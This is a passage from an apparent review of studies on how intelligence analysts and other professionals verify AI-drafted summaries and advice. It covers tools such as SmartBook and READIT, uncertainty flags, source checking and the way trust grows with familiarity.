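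A result more relevant to flags concerns statements about the source of the advice. Some advice came with a statement that its source had "undergone extensive testing and training", and some with a statement that testing was still under way. Averaged over AI and human advice, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with the first statement and 4.6% with the second, while the public's rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Professionals may therefore pay more attention than the public to a detector's track record if its designers provide one. Paying attention to the statements did not help in this experiment, because they had no connection to whether the advice was right.

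The participants were cadets rather than intelligence analysts, and all the evidence they needed was in a picture on the screen. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to correct an answer when they received no advice.

### Editing a machine-written draft

SmartBook, a system that drafts reports on unfolding events, is closer to an analyst's ordinary work. It groups news articles into events and uses a language model to write questions about each one (Reddy, Lee and colleagues, *SMARTBOOK*, 2023). Other models find relevant passages in the articles, and a language model summarises the five best for each question, with citations. An analyst can trace a claim in the summary to its original context, but SmartBook does not flag doubtful claims.

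To test the drafts, Reddy and colleagues asked one analyst with ten years' experience to edit 94 summaries, mostly about the war in Ukraine, until they met professional standards. The analyst deleted only 2.3% of the text, but insertions amounted to 49.6%. About 15% of the summaries needed no changes.

The low deletion rate could mean that the drafts were good, that the analyst checked them lightly, or some of both. The edits give some support to the first explanation, because much of the added text was evidence and detail, and an analyst who approved drafts without thinking would probably not have added so much. Missing information was the most common fault the analyst recorded in the summaries that needed changes.

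But the analyst classified 18.6% of those summaries as containing inaccurate information. That is compatible with few deletions, because a serious error can be very short. Changing "will" to "may" in a 600-character summary deletes four characters, or 0.7% of the text, but could change a commander's decision. The share of text deleted is therefore a poor measure of how many errors a draft contained.

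The citations are another reason for caution. Reddy and colleagues used an entailment model to compare SmartBook's sentences with the passages they cited, and it classified only 69.2% of the sentences as fully supported. Some of the rest were probably false alarms, and others may have been true statements with poor citations. An editor who knew the subject could reasonably have kept those sentences, but so would an editor who never checked the citations, and we can't tell from the published edits which happened.

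Planting errors in the drafts or logging which sources the analyst opened would have helped to distinguish good drafts from light checking.

Interviews with ten other analysts, mostly from military intelligence, suggest that they checked SmartBook's sources less as they got used to the system. At first they thoroughly checked whether the sources were authentic and whether the system had represented their context correctly. Eight of the ten considered its information accurate and reliable. Three felt no need for research beyond what it displayed, while three others felt more was needed. Two said their trust depended on how much harm a mistake could cause.

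This decline in checking is reasonable if the early checks found few errors, but it is a risk if the tool later fails on an unfamiliar subject. The study was too short to show what happens after months of use. Reddy and colleagues relied on interviews, so the size of the decline is unknown.

The study also included two decision-makers from Canadian government boards, the kind of people who receive finished reports. They considered sources important, but less so than getting timely information in a suitable format. If other decision-makers share this view, they are unlikely to check sources themselves when an analyst has stopped doing so.

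Reddy and colleagues propose giving each claim a "verification score" based on factors such as how credible its source is and whether other sources agree. Analysts could quickly add claims with high scores to a report, but would need to fully review those with low scores. This would save time, but high scores, like green marks, could reassure analysts about claims that are wrong.

### Transparency, trust and performance

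*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of READIT, a tool that groups news reports by topic and summarises them. The researchers designed both versions using the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), which turns the intelligence community's nine tradecraft standards, set out in ICD 203, into a checklist for rating AI systems.

| Feature | Fuller version | Basic version |
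|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news reports | Yes | Yes |
| Original articles | Yes | No |
| Chart of topic clusters | Yes | No |
| Scores for how well keywords fit a topic | Yes | No |
| Information about the data and models | Yes | No |
| Timeline of topics | Clickable | Fixed |

*Trustworthy AI-DSS and Validation of MAST* (Salehi et al., 2024) tested these versions on 23 intelligence analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security. Each analyst had about an hour to find a terrorist plot in a collection of fictitious news reports, which included false leads, and write 250 words about it. The researchers scored the analysts' write-ups from 1 to 5.

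| Average rating or score | Fuller version (11 analysts) | Basic version (12 analysts) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total on the MAST checklist (9 to 36) | 27.8 | 19.9 | .002 |
| General trust (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 4.42 | .119 |
| Trust in the system's purpose (1 to 7) | 4.09 | 2.77 | .013 |
| Credibility of its information | 5.39 | 4.44 | .033 |
| Quality of the analyst's report (1 to 5) | 2.82 | 3.33 | .505 |

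Only the fuller version let analysts read the original articles. Analysts who used it found its information more credible and were more inclined to believe that the system could help them with their task. Their reports were slightly worse on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The test was too small to rule out a real benefit, however. From the published averages and spreads, the difference in report scores has a standard error of about

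√(1.94²/11 + 1.67²/12) = 0.76

A study of this size would reliably detect only a difference of more than two points on the five-point scale, so the fuller version could have improved reports by a whole point and still produced these results by chance. The chart of topic clusters may also have confused people. In pilot tests, non-expert participants thought larger bubbles meant more important topics, when they only meant more frequent ones.

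Neither version flagged doubtful claims. The designers treated the keyword and similarity scores as measures of uncertainty, but a score for how well the word "explosion" fits a topic does not show whether a sentence in a summary is wrong. The analysts did not rate the fuller version significantly higher for communicating uncertainty, which suggests they found the scores of limited use. The software recorded what analysts did during the task, but Salehi and colleagues left analyzing those records to future work, so it is not known how often analysts opened the original articles.

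An earlier design included something like a flag. When doubts about the underlying material passed a threshold, it displayed an alert, highlighted the text responsible and suggested generating another summary. Cohen and colleagues showed a mock-up to 43 online participants, who watched a demonstration but could not use the tool. Those who saw the fuller design, which included the alert, trusted it significantly more than those who saw the basic one. The list of features for the version that the analysts used does not include the alert, so the only evidence on it comes from the online participants, who were not analysts and had nothing to check.

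Salehi and colleagues also tested alerts on professionals in a different job, asking 146 US airport security officers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The officers gave their own answer before seeing an AI's. In the fuller version, the AI also displayed its confidence as a percentage, and the software could warn officers of high uncertainty before they made a final decision. This version included other aids, such as a check of the document's expiry date.

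The AI was right on only about 56% of these deliberately difficult pairs. Officers with the fuller version took 13.3 seconds per decision and were right 77% of the time, compared with 11.3 seconds and 75% for the others. The gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, but their general trust in the system was significantly higher. As with the coloured phrases that IBM employees rated, a display of uncertainty raised trust in a system that made many errors. Airport officers' experience and professional duty to be careful do not seem to prevent this.

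### More material in less time

AI tools can help analysts find more information before a deadline. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, studied this with 29 soldiers from a German master's programme in intelligence and security. The soldiers had 30 minutes to work with 50 news articles on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. Fourteen used a tool that answered questions with references to the articles, summarised them, and labelled names and places. The other 15 used an ordinary keyword search.

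Participants had to cite at least one source for each factual answer. They then estimated the probability of several statements and rated their confidence in each judgement, given the quality of the information. Seven experienced military analysts answered the same questions without AI or a time limit, taking almost four hours on average. Their answers served as the standard for scoring.

The group with AI averaged 18.2 points on the factual questions, compared with 11.5 for the other group. Its probability estimates were also closer to the experts'. The gain was clearest for questions with short answers, such as who controlled the area. The differences were not significant for questions that required a longer argument.

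Better answers did not bring greater confidence in the sources. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that people in both groups may have felt they lacked time to examine everything relevant. A simpler reason not to expect a rise is that both groups worked from the same articles, and finding a passage faster does not make the newspaper that printed it more reliable. If analysts distinguish between the convenience of a tool and the quality of its sources, as ICD 203 expects them to, their confidence in the sources should stay about the same.

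The experiment also included two trick questions, and the correct answer to both was "none". One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas. The AI search answered both incorrectly. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the model always finds some passage that could answer the question. Its answer would come with a reference, so a hurried analyst might see a real document and assume it settled the matter. The published averages for each group of questions do not show how many participants accepted these answers.

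The tool did not flag doubtful answers, and the researchers did not report how often participants opened the articles. Participants had to cite a source, but they could copy the reference the tool supplied. The higher scores therefore show that AI assistance helped soldiers gather facts quickly, but not that the soldiers checked them.

A study of AI in FactSet, a platform that supplies data to financial analysts, found a similar mixture of benefits and problems. Reports drew on 26% more distinct sources, but the analysts' relative forecast accuracy was lower where information demands were greater. In forecasting research, relative accuracy usually means accuracy compared with that of other analysts covering the same company.

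One possible reason is that analysts had more material than they could evaluate. Suppose an analyst has just enough time to read 20 sources properly. If the report cites 26% more, or about 25, the analyst can read only 79% of them. The report would look better researched even though the analyst had read no more. The extra sources might also have contained conflicting information that was hard to combine into one forecast, even for an analyst who read them all.

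The FactSet result shows why the number of sources in a report is a poor measure of verification. An analyst may have read every cited document closely, or may have opened none of them because a tool found them all. Forecast accuracy doesn't measure checking either, since events that no document predicted can make a forecast fail.

### Flags and source checking in these studies

These studies of professionals are often relevant to flags only indirectly. The table separates what each one tested from what it recorded about checking.

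| Study | Participants | Did it test flags? | Did it measure source checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and the public | No, it tested advice with a statement about prior testing | No |
| Reddy and colleagues, SmartBook | 11 analysts and two decision-makers | No, only AI drafts with source links | Only through interviews |
| Salehi and colleagues, READIT | 23 analysts | No, it tested a group of transparency features | The software recorded behaviour, but the researchers did not analyse it |
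| Salehi and colleagues, photographs | 146 airport officers | Yes, but together with other features | No |
| Nitzl and colleagues | 29 soldiers | No, only AI assistance | No, though participants had to cite sources |
| FactSet study | Financial analysts | No, only AI assistance | No, it counted sources in reports |

The small test of SumSifter also had links but no flags.

None of the studies in the table isolated the effect of flagging individual claims in a report or compared how often analysts opened sources with and without flags. The experiments with online participants remain more informative on these questions, even though those participants had less knowledge and less at stake than analysts.

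The studies are also of little help in predicting how flags would affect which claims an analyst checks. Under the earlier rule, a reader checks a claim if the expected benefit is greater than the effort. A specialist is more likely to recognise an error after opening the source and gains more from finding it, so both flagged and unflagged claims become more worth checking. Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and a check takes five minutes. A reader who would recognise the error 40% of the time should check only if finding it is worth at least 250 minutes of effort. For a specialist who would recognise it 80% of the time, the threshold is 125 minutes.

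Experience with the tool can also make a specialist less likely to check. If the specialist has used it for a year and believes that only 1% of its claims are wrong, the threshold rises to 625 minutes, well above that of the less knowledgeable reader. The SmartBook interviews are consistent with this, since the analysts checked less as they came to trust the system. Analysts in a one-session experiment with an unfamiliar tool would probably be at their most careful.

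Even specialists missed more than a quarter of the planted errors in the *DeepFact* study. Expertise may help more with some errors than others. For example, an analyst who follows a shipping company could notice an impossible route at once, but would need to open the manifest to discover that a plausible cargo was invented.

### What analysts want to see

Before designing SmartBook, Reddy and colleagues asked the ten analysts what they wanted from an AI assistant and had them work through a sample report. The analysts wanted to understand how the system reached its conclusions and to trace its information to the original sources. They expected dependable information and transparent reasoning from an AI, much as they would from a colleague. Six of the ten were content to supervise it as they would a junior analyst. The other four wanted more control, for example over which sources it used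 and how it shaped the narrative.

The analysts preferred source links and explanations to bare flags, but people do not always use the features they request. The analysts who wanted traceable sources later checked them less thoroughly. Judging machine-written reports by the standards they apply to colleagues could also mislead them, because a colleague who writes fluently and cites a document has usually read it.

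A project with the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, which hosted the test of SumSifter, focused on how to display uncertainty. Planchart writes in *visual conventions* that there are no established ways to show confidence and uncertainty in summaries, which limits analysts' ability to validate them. Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues present the project's results in *Addressing uncertainty in LLM outputs for trust calibration* (2025). They developed and evaluated eight ways of marking uncertainty in a machine-written summary. They also proposed a ten-feature validation system in which three virtual agents would help the analyst examine the text.

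The team built four prototypes of this system, one interactive and three as videos. Researchers can use a video to explain a mark to analysts, but not to learn how analysts would use it under a deadline. Shared conventions for the marks would still be useful. If one tool used amber for a poor match with the source and another used it for low model confidence, an analyst who moved between them could easily look for the wrong kind of error.

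*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes a plan by researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, to study how analysts interpret information about uncertainty. The plan includes interviews about the uncertainty that analysts already face in their work and about AI output that communicates uncertainty. The laboratory published the plan in July 2025, before results were available.

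Interviews of this kind could uncover misunderstandings that click records would not show. For example, an analyst might take "low confidence" to mean that the source is weak, when it means that the software's sentence may not match the source. The analyst might then look for a better document instead of rereading the one cited.
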